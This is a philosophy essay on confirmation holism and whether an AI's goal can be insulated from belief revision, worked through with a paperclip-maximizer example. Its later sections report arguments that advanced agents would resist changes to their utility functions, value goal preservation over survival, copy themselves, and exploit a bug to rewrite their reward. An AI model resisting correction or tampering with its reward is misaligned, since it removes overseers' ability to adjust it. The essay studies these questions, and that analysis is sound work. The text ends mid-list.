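# Can Any Goal Be Insulated from Revision in an Agent That Revises Its Beliefs Holistically?

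## What it would mean to insulate a goal

Confirmation holism is the thesis that evidence bears on beliefs only as a group. When an observation contradicts what a person expected, they must give up some belief, but the observation alone doesn't determine which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued for this thesis for physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended it to all beliefs, including those of logic and mathematics, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*.

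A goal is insulated if no change in the agent's beliefs can alter it. An agent has to state its goal in concepts, generally the same ones it uses to describe the world. As it learns, it may come to understand those concepts differently, and it could then end up pursuing something other than its original goal without ever having decided to change course. Whether any goal can be insulated depends partly on how freely beliefs can change, a question that Duhem and Quine both addressed.

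### Duhem's thesis

Duhem first stated the idea in 1894, twelve years before his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, as Brenner (1990) notes in *Holism a century ago*. One of his main examples concerns polarised light. The physicist F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarised ray runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. To refute him, another physicist, O. Wiener, used this assumption to predict that a beam of light and its reflection should produce alternating dark and light bands parallel to the reflecting surface. No such bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

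Duhem objected that the prediction did not follow from Neumann's assumption alone. Wiener had also assumed, among much else, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates that intensity. The missing bands prove that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Henri Poincaré found a way to keep Neumann's assumption by taking the mean potential energy as the measure of intensity instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out the seat of an illness from its effects on the whole body because he cannot take the patient apart as a watchmaker can a watch.

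Verhaegh retells two well-known cases from astronomy in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*. In the nineteenth century, the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury departed from what Newton's theory predicted. The two problems had the same logical form, but astronomers solved them in opposite ways. For Uranus, they kept Newton's law of gravity and gave up their belief about the number of planets, which led them to discover Neptune. For Mercury, they eventually gave up Newton's law.

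Duhem left the choice in such cases to what he called good sense, which can make a position unreasonable even when logic permits it. He did not think that the choice is arbitrary, or that a determined physicist can always rescue a hypothesis by adjusting others. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Adolf Grünbaum and other critics wrongly attribute the second view to him.

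Another of Duhem's examples resembles the problem about goals. Physicists define free fall as uniformly accelerated motion. Suppose that sensitive instruments detect a slightly uneven acceleration in a fall that anyone would call free. The physicist can still call it a free fall and change the definition, along with the mechanics built on it, or keep the definition and say that the fall was not really free because the air resisted it. The words "free fall" survive either way, but they lose either their definition or their application to this fall. Physicists prefer the second option because the first would overturn a large and successful theory, though Duhem insisted that logic does not compel them. He added that people have abandoned principles that looked just as safe. For thousands of years carpenters and surveyors had in effect defined a straight line as the path of a ray of light, until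 diffraction led physicists to give up the law that light travels in straight lines.

### Quine's two claims

Severo (2012), in *Confirmation Holism and Underdetermination in Quine's Thought*, points out that Duhem exempted logic, mathematics, and sciences such as physiology that he thought closer to plain observation from his thesis, while Quine exempted nothing. Quine wrote that statements about the external world meet experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. Beliefs near the edge, such as the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, are ones people would readily revise after a surprising experience. Physics and logic lie further in. The difference is one of degree and reflects only how likely people are in practice to revise one belief rather than another.

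Quine concluded from this picture that any statement can be "held true come what may" if the believer makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. A person could keep believing in the brick houses, despite the evidence of their own eyes, by saying they had hallucinated or even by amending the laws of logic. Quine also concluded that "no statement is immune to revision". His example was the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true. Some had proposed giving up this law to simplify quantum mechanics.

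In *Evidential Holism*, Morrison treats these two claims as distant consequences of holism's starting point, though people often quote them as if they were holism itself. The starting point is the modest claim that statements imply observable consequences only jointly. Concluding that evidence confirms only whole bodies of statements requires a further assumption, that whatever yields a prediction is also what the result confirms, and most theories of confirmation reject it. For goals, the important claim is the one about revision, and much depends on what "can" means in it.

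David Chalmers distinguishes two readings of Quine's claims as claims about rational belief. On the pragmatist reading, a person can rationally accept or reject any statement whatever the evidence. On the empiricist reading, for every statement, some possible evidence would oblige a rational person to reject it. Topey, in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, argues that Quine can't have meant either. The empiricist reading contradicts Quine's first claim, because a person can't rationally hold a statement come what may if some evidence would oblige them to drop it. The pragmatist reading makes every hypothesis as good as its rivals, yet in the same paper Quine called it a scientific error to believe in Homer's gods rather than in physical objects.

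Topey proposes a minimal reading on which both claims concern only consistency, not whether keeping or giving up a statement would be sensible. On this reading, a person can consistently keep or give up any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs. Quine and Joseph Ullian later wrote that one can hold just about any hypothesis unrefuted, "though sometimes doing so requires madness".

Grünbaum objected that such a weak thesis is a truism, because anyone can save a sentence by changing what its words mean. In his example, which Verhaegh discusses, a scientist keeps the sentence "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis as he used it was "probably trivial". He saw no need to exclude such cases, since he doubted there is a principled line between changing a meaning and changing one's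 mind about the facts. Many philosophers do not share this doubt.

Severo distinguishes another strong version that Quine disowned. Suppose that a hypothesis H and a background theory T together imply an observation O, and that O turns out to be false. Quine held that there is always more than one way to weaken H or T so that together they no longer imply O. The stronger claim is that one can always keep H and find a new background theory that, together with H, predicts what happened. That would require a new explanation to be available whenever a prediction fails, but anomalies in science have often gone unexplained for decades.

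Quine also softened his claim about scope. In 1951 he took the whole of science to be the unit of empirical significance. Forty years later he called this "needlessly strong" and spoke of "chunks" of science, clusters of sentences just large enough to imply an observable effect. Many commentators see this as a retreat, while Verhaegh sees a shift of emphasis. Whoever is right about Quine, Verhaegh relies on a useful distinction between being open to revision in principle and being at stake in every prediction. A belief about paperclips, for example, could be open to revision and still remain unchanged through any number of discoveries in astronomy.

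Topey uses the name Defeasibility for the principle that, for any thinker and any statement, some possible evidence would make it irrational for the thinker to keep believing the statement. The case for it is that people choose between whole systems of belief by their simplicity, continuity with earlier systems, predictive scope and fruitfulness. Because these are virtues of whole systems, we have no reason to expect any particular statement to belong to the best system whatever the evidence. Topey concedes that this does not prove the principle, because some statement might happen to belong to the best system regardless of the evidence.

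Under the minimal reading, no belief that bears on a goal is immune to revision, so an agent can always reinterpret the goal without contradicting itself. That is a problem for anyone trying to protect the goal, but the agent can also keep the old interpretation forever, just as consistently, if it accepts strange beliefs elsewhere. What the agent would do depends on how it chooses among consistent revisions, which the minimal reading doesn't specify.

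### Wording, application and ranking

A terminal goal, or final goal, is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Other goals are instrumental. For example, an agent that wants ore only because it needs metal will lose interest in mining once it finds a better source of metal. According to a familiar argument, a rational agent never changes its terminal goal, because it judges every action, including changing its goal, by the goal it has now, and changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several other writers on artificial intelligence.

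Totschnig objects that the finality argument treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes. The argument may well rule out deliberately exchanging one goal for another, but it is weaker against reinterpretation, where a goal's wording stays the same but what its terms apply to changes. An agent that reinterprets its goal thinks it has learned what the goal was all along rather than abandoned it, and it checks its new plans against the goal as it now understands it.

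Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose terminal goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach into paperclips. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what the machine would count as a paperclip. Would staples qualify, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometres long, too small to hold anything we would call paper? In his hardest case, the machine has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, as raw material. It can still make objects exactly like the clips on an office desk, and the question is whether they are paperclips when nothing is left for them to clip.

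Quine observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of exactly the same animals, although they differ in meaning. While there was plenty of paper, "object of this shape" and "object that can hold sheets of paper together" were in roughly that position for the paperclip maker. Beliefs that link a goal's terms to things in the world may be called bridge beliefs. The machine's experience gave it no reason to choose between two of these, that whatever has this shape is a paperclip and that whatever can do this job is a paperclip, but it has to choose once the paper is gone.

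The example shows why we need to ask whether a goal's wording, application or ranking has changed, not just whether the goal has. The wording is the sentence or symbol that states the goal. The application is what the goal's terms apply to. For a general term like "paperclip", Quine and other logicians call this the term's extension. The ranking is the order in which the goal places outcomes.

These can come apart. An agent can translate its goal into another language and go on exactly as before, so that only the wording is different. A goal worded as "keep a good supply of paperclips" might keep both its wording and its application while the agent comes to prefer a steady supply to one enormous heap, which is a change of ranking. In Petersen's case the wording stays and the application moves, and it takes the ranking with it. Let *P*(*K*) be the set of objects that the machine counts as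 paperclips when its beliefs are *K*. The value of an outcome *o* is then

*V*(*o*, *K*) = the number of objects in *o* that belong to *P*(*K*).

The formula is the same for all *K*, but the values it gives depend on *K*. Suppose one outcome has a billion clip-shaped objects and no paper, and another has a million clips in offices that still use them. If being clip-shaped is enough to count as a paperclip, the first outcome scores a billion and the second a million. If a paperclip also has to be usable, the first scores zero and the second still scores a million, so the order reverses. The machine can truthfully report throughout that it prefers more paperclips to fewer.

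Anyone who claims that a goal is insulated must therefore say at which level. Insulating the wording takes little, since a line of text that nothing overwrites would be enough. But people who worry about what an agent will do care about how the goal is applied and ranked. The definition covers only changes that come about through belief. A goal may also change if someone rewrites the machine's code or if the machine's memory decays, but those are failures of security or engineering, unrelated to holism.

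### The argument against insulation

Totschnig comes closest to stating the case against insulation in full. An agent, he argues, defines its goal in terms of its understanding of the world, so that when it learns, its understanding of the goal will probably shift as well. Combined with Duhem and Quine, this gives an argument in four steps:

1. A learning agent revises its beliefs holistically: it can answer any unexpected observation in more than one way, and no belief is exempt from revision.
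2. The concepts in which the agent states its goal get their content from those beliefs.
3. So a revision of the agent's beliefs can change the content of its goal, even if the wording stays the same.
4. So no goal is insulated.

On Topey's minimal reading, the first premise is almost undeniable, but it supports only the weak conclusion that an agent could reinterpret any goal without contradicting itself, much as Grünbaum's scientist could call arsenic buttermilk. That is enough to defeat insulation in the strict sense of the definition, but it gives no reason to expect that a sensible agent would ever reinterpret its goal this way. To give such a reason, the argument needs something like Defeasibility, applied to the agent's bridge beliefs. There would have to be evidence that makes it unreasonable to keep counting the old things as paperclips.

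The second premise does not follow from the first without a further assumption, because confirmation holism is about evidence and the second premise is about content. That assumption is usually verificationism, the view that the meaning of a sentence is its method of verification. If evidence bears on whole bodies of belief together, and the meaning of a sentence is a matter of how evidence bears on it, then meaning belongs to whole bodies of belief too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* lists this among the direct arguments for holism about meaning, and Block's *Holism* (1998) calls confirmation holism the best-known motive for such views. Severo explains that Quine considered questions of meaning and questions of fact inseparable in any case. Few philosophers now accept verificationism in its original form, so this argument is open to challenge.

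However, the argument requires only that some revisable beliefs help to settle what the goal's terms apply to, not that every belief contributes to the content of every concept. Totschnig supports roughly this claim with the example of the metre, which scientists define in terms of light, vacuum and the second. Each of those terms is defined by further terms, and the whole vocabulary depends on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. Someone given a goal today that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning bodies release, would have to decide whether to read it as its authors did or as they would have meant it had they known better.

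None of the four steps implies that the goal's wording will change. Totschnig expects defenders of the finality argument to reply that the goal at least nominally remains the same, and he grants this. But he denies that keeping the same wording gives anyone control over what the agent does, because nobody can foresee how the agent will come to understand the words.

Attempts to insulate a goal differ in which part of the argument they resist. The most direct way to reject the first premise is to exempt certain beliefs by decree, as one can in a formal theory of belief revision by marking a sentence that no revision may remove. Under a softer policy, every belief is logically open to revision, but the agent revises others before the protected ones. Scientists treat the central claims of a theory this way, and Quine thought that the apparent necessity of mathematics came from the same habit.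 Severo quotes him on "our unstated policy of shielding mathematics" by giving up other beliefs instead. This policy is compatible with the first premise and relies on the claim that any statement can be held true.

Other approaches challenge the second premise. A designer could store the goal separately from the beliefs, where the process that updates them cannot reach it. This protects the goal's wording, but it protects the application only if the store also contains everything that determines what the words apply to. A designer could also try to give the goal's terms a content that does not vary with belief, either by defining them explicitly or by tying "paperclip" directly to certain things in the world, so that it refers to them whatever the agent comes to believe about them.

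Another response is to accept that learning will disturb the goal and plan to repair it. When the agent replaces its model of the world, it translates the old goal into the new model, preserving as much of the ranking as it can. The remaining response is to accept that no goal can be insulated. It is disputed whether goals are tested against evidence together with beliefs. If they are, some changes to a goal would be corrections, and insulating a mistaken goal would leave the agent worse off.

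## Telling a changed goal from a better understood one

Suppose the paperclip maker keeps making clips after the paper runs out. It may be applying its existing idea of a paperclip to a new situation, or it may have acquired a new idea of what a paperclip is. Insulation is supposed to prevent the change of idea while still letting the machine learn which objects fit the idea it has. To judge whether a method of insulation works, we need some way to tell which of these has happened.

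The machine's goal stays the same only if its way of deciding what counts as a paperclip stays the same. *P*(*K*), the set of objects it counts as paperclips, can change without a change of goal. When the machine discovers that what looked like a box of clips is a photograph of one, the set changes, but nobody would say that the goal did.

### Two ways of giving up a statement

Philosophers have mostly argued about this difference in connection with Quine's claim that no statement is immune to revision. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson were willing to grant the claim in their reply, *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956), but they distinguished giving up a statement because it is admitted to be false from giving it up because a concept has been changed or dropped. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, people would stop agreeing that all bachelors are unmarried, but they would not have discovered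 anything about bachelors. An analytic statement, one that is true because of what its words mean, would then be one that nobody can rationally reject while its words keep their meaning.

This reply relies on a distinction between meaning and fact that Quine doubted anyone could draw. On the Quinean view described by Giaquinto (1996), nothing would mark the rejection of a sentence as a change in our language rather than our theory. If that is right, there may be no fact about whether the paperclip maker has changed its goal or come to understand it better. In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"* (2011), David Chalmers allows that Grice and Strawson could decline to define the difference in terms Quine would accept. But he thinks this would leave the challenge unanswered, and he looks for an answer in the work of Rudolf Carnap, Quine's main target.

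### Verdicts on described cases

In 1955 Carnap proposed a procedure for finding out what a word means to a speaker. To learn what someone means by the German word *Pferd*, an investigator describes possible objects and asks whether the speaker would call each one a *Pferd*. How the speaker would answer, including about cases nobody has described to them, determines the word's intension. Chalmers defines an intension as a function from each possible case to the things the word applies to in that case. The intension of "paperclip" therefore covers worlds without paper as well as the actual one. A word's meaning changes for a speaker between two times if the speaker's verdict on at least one possible case would differ.

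Chalmers illustrates the idea with a man, Fred, who asserts that all bachelors are untidy. Someone shows Fred a tidy, unmarried man of 25. Fred replies that the man is not a bachelor, because bachelors have to be over 30. Shown a man of 35 with a spotless apartment, Fred points to the man's messy sock drawer and denies that the man is tidy. Fred can do this indefinitely, which is what Quine meant by holding a statement true come what may.

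Whether Fred has changed the meaning of "bachelor" depends on what he would have said earlier. Suppose someone had described the tidy 25-year-old to him before he met any such man. If he would have said the man was too young to be a bachelor, his later judgment was "prefigured", and he had an unusual concept all along. If he would have called the man a bachelor, the later judgment was "postfigured", and by Carnap's criterion the word's meaning has changed.

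Carnap's procedure is too simple. A speaker who is bad at arithmetic might judge that 36 + 27 = 73 in every possible case, which would make the sentence analytic for that speaker even though it is false. Chalmers therefore considers what the speaker would say if they reasoned ideally, and accepts that this gives up Carnap's hope of defining meaning purely by behaviour. He also requires each case to be described fully enough to determine the verdict, since people can change their minds about a sketchily described case without changing what they mean.

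Saul Kripke argued that water is H2O in every possible world, even as the word is used by speakers who know no chemistry. Another difficulty is that such speakers can't be expected to reach that verdict. Chalmers avoids the problem by asking them to suppose that the described case is how things actually are. If the liquid in our lakes turned out to be another substance, XYZ, then "water" would have applied to XYZ. Similarly, we can ask what the paperclip maker would count as a paperclip if it found that its own world had no paper left.

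### Chalmers's test

Complete descriptions of possible worlds are far too long for anyone to consider, so Chalmers offers a second version that needs only evidence. It uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The conditional credence cr(*S* | *E*) is a subject's credence in *S* supposing *E* is true. Bayesians, who treat learning as updating credences, hold that when someone learns *E*, their new credence in *S* should equal their earlier cr(*S* | *E*).

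Chalmers states this rule for sentences, with one added condition. Take a fully rational subject who learns *E*, and nothing else, between time 1 and time 2. If the content of the sentence *S* does not change in between, then

cr₂(*S*) = cr₁(*S* | *E*).

The added condition is needed because a sentence gets its credence from the proposition it expresses. If *S* comes to express a different proposition, a subject can update perfectly on every proposition and still end up with a credence in *S* that does not match. So when the two credences differ, either the subject has been irrational at some point or the content of *S* has changed. Chalmers adds that the irrational cases don't help Quine, since everybody agrees that an irrational person can keep believing anything.

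The test works for giving up a sentence as well as for keeping one. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, Chalmers's notes on the same argument, uses Hilary Putnam's example of discovering that the furry creatures in our houses are robots remotely controlled from Mars. Putnam thought that we would then deny that all cats are animals. If our credence that cats are animals, given such a discovery, is already low, our concept of a cat allows for the discovery. If it is high and we would still deny the sentence afterwards, we would be changing the concept or making a mistake.

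A mismatch between earlier and later credences is more informative than a match. According to the notes, a high earlier credence means only that the case "need not" involve conceptual change. Topey gives an example in which meaning changes but the credences still match. If "equilateral" comes to mean "equiangular", a person's credence that all equilateral triangles in Euclidean geometry are equiangular is 1 both before and after the change.

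### The paperclip maker's numbers

Chalmers and his critics discuss sentences and concepts, and do not extend the test to goals. The extension is simple, because what a goal applies to depends on the agent's bridge beliefs, and the test can be run on those. Let *S* be "a clip with nothing to hold is still a paperclip", and let *E* be "there is no paper left".

If the machine's conditional credence cr₁(*S* | *E*) was 0.9 while there was still paper, and its credence in *S* is 0.9 after the paper has gone, it has only applied its goal to a new situation. The same is true if both numbers are 0.1. The machine will then stop counting nearly every clip it has made, but it would have predicted that losing the paper would have this effect. If the earlier number was 0.1 and the later one is 0.9, either its concept of a paperclip has changed or it has made an error. Insulating a goal's application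 should therefore mean preserving the intension of its terms while letting the set of objects that fall under them change as much as the facts require.

The difference can reverse the machine's choices. Suppose it tries to maximise the expected number of paperclips, and compares a world with a million clips and no paper to a world with 300,000 clips in use. The second world is worth 300,000. The first is worth a million multiplied by the machine's credence in *S*, which gives 100,000 if the credence is 0.1 and 900,000 if it is 0.9. The machine prefers the second world if its credence is below 0.3 and the first if it is above 0.3. A machine that started at 0.1 would therefore sacrifice clips to keep some paper in the world, but would no longer do so after moving to 0.9. Someone who doubted the machine's reports about its own credences could estimate them from choices like this one.

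The word "total" in Chalmers's principle is important here. Suppose that the week the paper ran out, the machine also found a letter from its designers explaining that they had only ever cared about the shape. We should then compare its current credence in *S* with its earlier credence in *S* given both the missing paper and the letter. That earlier credence might have been 0.9 all along, even if the credence given the missing paper alone was 0.1. Anyone who left out the letter would wrongly conclude that the machine had changed its goal.

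The comparison also has to cover a long enough period. If a credence rises by 0.02 a month more than the evidence warrants, the change won't look alarming in any one month, but over 40 months the excess adds up to 0.8, enough to take the credence from 0.1 to 0.9. To catch this, we have to compare the final credence with the one the machine would have assigned at the start if given all 40 months of evidence.

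### Whether Bayesian learning protects a goal

If an agent always satisfies Chalmers's principle, its goal is safer than the argument against insulation would suggest. Let *D* be a complete description of one way the world might be, including everything the machine would ever learn in it. Suppose the machine now learns *E*, which is part of *D*. Supposing both *D* and *E* is then the same as supposing *D* alone, so

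cr₂(*S* | *D*) = cr₁(*S* | *D* and *E*) = cr₁(*S* | *D*).

The machine's verdict on the completely described case has not changed. Learning rules out some cases and makes others more likely, but it doesn't change the machine's verdicts on the cases that remain. On this picture, the machine can revise any ordinary belief about the world but not the intension of "paperclip".

Chalmers argues for a similar conclusion, and Topey sets out the argument in full. Take the conditional "if *D*, then *S*", where cr(*S* | *D*), the credence in *S* given *D*, is very high. The conditional is false only if *D* is true and *S* is false. Since *D* is complete as far as evidence goes, any evidence either conflicts with it or follows from it. Evidence that conflicts with *D* makes the conditional certain, and evidence that follows from *D* cannot push credence in the conditional below cr(*S* | *D*). So no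 evidence can make the conditional doubtful. A list of such conditionals, one for each way the world might be, would be a set of bridge beliefs that no rational learning could overturn.

Topey objects that the argument assumes a rational thinker is certain of whatever follows logically from what they suppose. That assumption alone makes every theorem of logic immune to evidence. Quine's followers think evidence could give someone good reason to change their logic, so they have no reason to accept the assumption. The calculation about the paperclip maker depends on the same assumption, because it treats *D* and *E* together as equivalent to *D*. Its conclusion that the goal is protected therefore applies only to a machine that never revises its logic, whereas the agent Quine described can revise its logic.

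*Quinean Updates* (2018) defends Quine from within the Bayesian framework, arguing that his two claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with Bayesianism and that Chalmers's criticisms miss them. *Is Bayesianism Inconsistent with Empiricism?*, a talk abstract, similarly argues that Chalmers has not produced a statement immune to revision, and that conditionalization actually supports the claim that a rational agent may hold any statement true come what may.

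Conditionalization could support that claim, since it restricts how credences change but not what they are at the start. A machine might begin with a high credence that staples are paperclips, conditional on its running out of wire. When the wire ran out, it would start making staples, and it would pass the test. Its designers would object that they had given it the wrong goal, not that the goal had changed.

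### Words that have to keep their meaning

Chalmers admits that the version of his account based on intensions has a gap. It describes cases in a basic vocabulary, and a speaker's verdict on a case might change because the words in the description have changed meaning. Suppose the machine gradually comes to use "paper" for anything people write on, including screens. If someone then asks it about a world without paper, it will consider a different world than before. The procedure can't check the basic vocabulary itself, because it would be describing the cases in the words it was testing. Limiting that vocabulary to words for how things look and feel may not help, since Bennett, in *Analytic–Synthetic*, holds that these are as open to conceptual revision as any others.

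The evidence-based version has less of a problem. Topey quotes Chalmers's explanation that a subject who learns something need not put it into words. The sentence *E*, as the subject originally used it, only has to be true of what the subject later learned. So the person running the test has to decide whether the shortage that occurred is the one the machine was asked to suppose. That is easy for a paper shortage, but it would be much harder if the agent had replaced its whole model of the world and no longer used the old terms.

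### Changes of meaning that an agent can foresee

Topey's main objection is that the test will miss some changes of meaning, because people can have good or bad reasons for changing what they mean. If Fred protected his sentence by making it mean that Jupiter is larger than Mercury, he would have made some kind of mistake. Chalmers could reply that the mistake is only practical and that Fred's reasoning about evidence is still sound. But Quine saw no sharp distinction between practical reasons and reasons for belief, so his followers can reject that reply.

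If evidence can give a rational agent reason to change what it means by a word, the agent can take this into account in advance. Topey's example is "All vixens are foxes". Someone who heard several thousand English speakers deny this sentence would have strong evidence of having misunderstood it, and ought to start using it as the others do. It would be strange for this person to reject the sentence after hearing the denials but accept it when only supposing they had heard them. So their credence in the sentence, conditional on hearing the denials, should be low from the start. It will then match their credence after hearing them, even though the meaning has changed in between.

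Suppose the paperclip maker ought to take "paperclip" to mean "useful for holding paper" as long as there is paper, but once there is none, it would be more convenient to use the word for anything of the right shape. While it still has paper, the machine considers whether useless clips would count as paperclips if there were no paper. If it uses the meaning that its present evidence supports, its conditional credence is close to 0. When it later switches to the new meaning, its credence jumps to nearly 1, and the test detects the change. If it instead uses the meaning that would be appropriate without paper, its conditional credence is already close to 1, so the test detects nothing when it later makes the same switch.

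Topey thinks that the second way of supposing is right, and that Quine's followers in particular are committed to it, but concedes that the argument is not conclusive. If Topey is right, a rational agent never violates the principle, whether or not meanings change, so a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 would always be a sign of irrationality. Chalmers could then no longer use rational violations to show that Quine needs a notion of meaning.

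Heck, in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Quine's view of reasons. If you learned that most people, and the dictionaries, use "bachelor" for a man who is not in an exclusive relationship, married or not, you could reasonably stop accepting the sentence "All bachelors are unmarried". You can also reasonably give that sentence a low credence now, on the supposition that all this is true. So by Chalmers's criterion the sentence's meaning has not changed, though it plainly seems to have. One could try to exclude evidence about how people use words, but Heck replies that this requires already knowing which facts determine meaning, which the criterion was supposed to help us discover.

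Chalmers accepts that many people use words in this deferential way, so that part of what they mean by "bachelor" is whatever their community means by it. A paperclip maker built to use words this way would have a goal partly about language. If people started calling staples paperclips, it would make staples, and the numbers would match throughout. Its designers might welcome a correction from people who knew what they had intended, but anyone able to influence the usage could also redirect the machine.

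Heck's other example shows that the appeal to ideal reasoning can conceal moral and political judgments. Noah Webster's dictionary of 1828 defined marriage as a legal union of a man and a woman. Applying the test to a speaker like Webster means asking what he would have said about same-sex marriage had he known everything that has happened since. If he had refused to call it marriage, the reason might have been what the word meant to him, or stubbornness. An ideally rational Webster would not be stubborn, but deciding what he ought to have said means taking a position on the moral and political questions already in dispute. Such questions rarely arise for a goal about paperclips, but they would arise constantly for a goal of treating people fairly. Two observers with different views of fairness could run the same test and disagree about whether the agent had changed its goal or understood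 it better.

### Changes that an agent cannot foresee

Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, raises the opposite objection, that the test finds conceptual change where there is none. Rupert's evidence is that experience trains people to apply concepts in ways they can't predict from a description of the experience. In an experiment by Daniel Schwartz, people imagined a wide glass and a narrow glass of equal height, filled to the same level, and judged how far each must tilt before the water pours out. People seem to solve the problem through unconscious expectations about forces and movement, acquired by handling things. Mental images built from a verbal description get in the way.

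Scientists acquire similar skills in applying models and interpreting data, and Rupert treats successful science as our best example of rationality. A scientist might therefore judge a case differently after years in the laboratory without being irrational, even if she had not foreseen the new judgment. Rupert argues that the scientist's concept has not changed either, because cognitive science identifies a concept by what it represents and by its form as a mental symbol, and both can stay the same while the skill improves. Identifying concepts by how their users respond to evidence would also mean that hardly any two people shared a concept, since hardly any two respond to all evidence alike.

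Topey answers that someone who supposes they have some piece of evidence can in principle reason as well as someone who has it, and that a highly idealised notion of rationality is still coherent. That may be enough to save Chalmers's argument against Quine, but it is less helpful when the test is applied to a real machine, which will fall short of the ideal. After handling a billion clips, the machine may draw finer distinctions about what counts as one, and its old conditional credences would not reflect them.

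Rupert also points out that most people have no settled response to most of the evidence they could encounter. On first hearing the puzzles about personal identity, Rupert felt faced with a choice about how to apply the concept. The paperclip maker may be in the same position with Petersen's paperless world. If it never had a definite conditional credence about clips with nothing to hold, its later judgment is neither prefigured nor postfigured, and there is no earlier credence to compare it with.

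### Using the test in spite of the objections

To refute Quine, Chalmers needed a principled distinction between a change of meaning and a change of mind. Designers who only want to keep a machine's goal stable can do without one. If the probability the machine gives to something meeting its goal jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 on the same evidence, the machine now counts things it would not have counted before. The cause may be a new concept, an error or an improved skill. In each case, the designers have reason to investigate before they let the machine act on the new verdict, even if no one can ever tell whether the meaning changed.

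A match is harder to rely on if Topey and Heck are right, because the machine may have planned to change its meaning all along. But designers can ask in advance what evidence would change its verdict. They might decide to count a letter from themselves but not a new trend in how strangers use the word. Heck's objection does not affect this choice, because the designers are deciding which influences on the goal to accept, not claiming to have discovered which facts determine meaning.

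All of this requires a record made before the evidence arrives. The designers would have to ask the machine about staples, C-clamps and clips too small to hold paper while those cases were still hypothetical, and write down its answers and the circumstances it was asked to suppose. Where the machine has no settled answer, the designers can choose one for it then. If they don't, the machine will have to decide for itself when the case arises, and no test will show whether its decision kept to the original goal.

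## Storing the goal apart from the beliefs

The simplest way to insulate a goal is to keep it out of the belief system. Confirmation holism concerns how evidence bears on beliefs. If a goal is not a belief, an agent can revise everything it believes, perhaps even its logic, and still have the goal it started with.

### The Humean separation

David Hume thought people already work this way. He called reason "the slave of the passions", and held that reason cannot contradict a passion because a passion doesn't represent anything as being the case. His followers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by how they respond to perception. Someone who sees that the kettle is empty will stop believing that it is full. If they wanted it to be full, they will still want that, and will probably fill it. Philosophers disagree about how to make this contrast precise, but it suggests how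 a goal might survive any amount of evidence.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a version of Hume's theory on which reasoning can change a desire only if one of the premises is a desire. An agent that wants ore because it wants metal can reason its way out of wanting ore, since its desire for metal is one of the premises. But an agent with a single terminal goal has no other desire to reason from. On this theory, it can't reason its way out of that goal from facts alone, though the goal itself might still give it a reason to change it.

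In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses Hume to support what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He adds that the thesis does not require Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. But the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and does not imply that an agent will keep its goal.

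### Expected utility

Decision theory gives the separation a mathematical form. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) *U*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the agent gives to *s* if it does *a*, and *U*(*s*) is the value of *s* according to its goal. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. When it learns something, it changes *P* and leaves *U* alone.

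Suppose the paperclip maker can buy wire from two mills. It thinks the northern mill has a 0.9 chance of delivering enough wire for 1,000 clips and a 0.1 chance of delivering nothing, so an order there is worth 900 clips. The southern mill will certainly deliver enough for 600. The machine then learns that the northern mill's furnace has failed, and lowers the probability of delivery to 0.5. An order there is now worth only 500 clips, so the machine buys from the southern mill. It has reversed its decision, but it still values 1,000 clips as much as before.

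### Why an agent would protect its utility function

Something other than learning might still change *U*, including the agent itself if it can edit its own code. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a robot that values only winning games of chess. The robot would resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

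This is again the finality argument, that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. Bostrom calls the resulting tendency goal-content integrity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that switches from maximizing paperclips to minimizing them. The switch would probably leave the world with fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks keeping its goal can matter more to an agent than its own survival. A software agent that can copy itself may not care which copy survives, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

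Totschnig also gives a version of the argument that does not mention consequences. A rational agent would need a higher-ranking goal to justify changing its final goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher.

Whether an agent would really behave like this depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the value 1 whatever happens. They compare three kinds of agent:

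- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but does not realise that changing itself will change how it plays.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its changed self will play.

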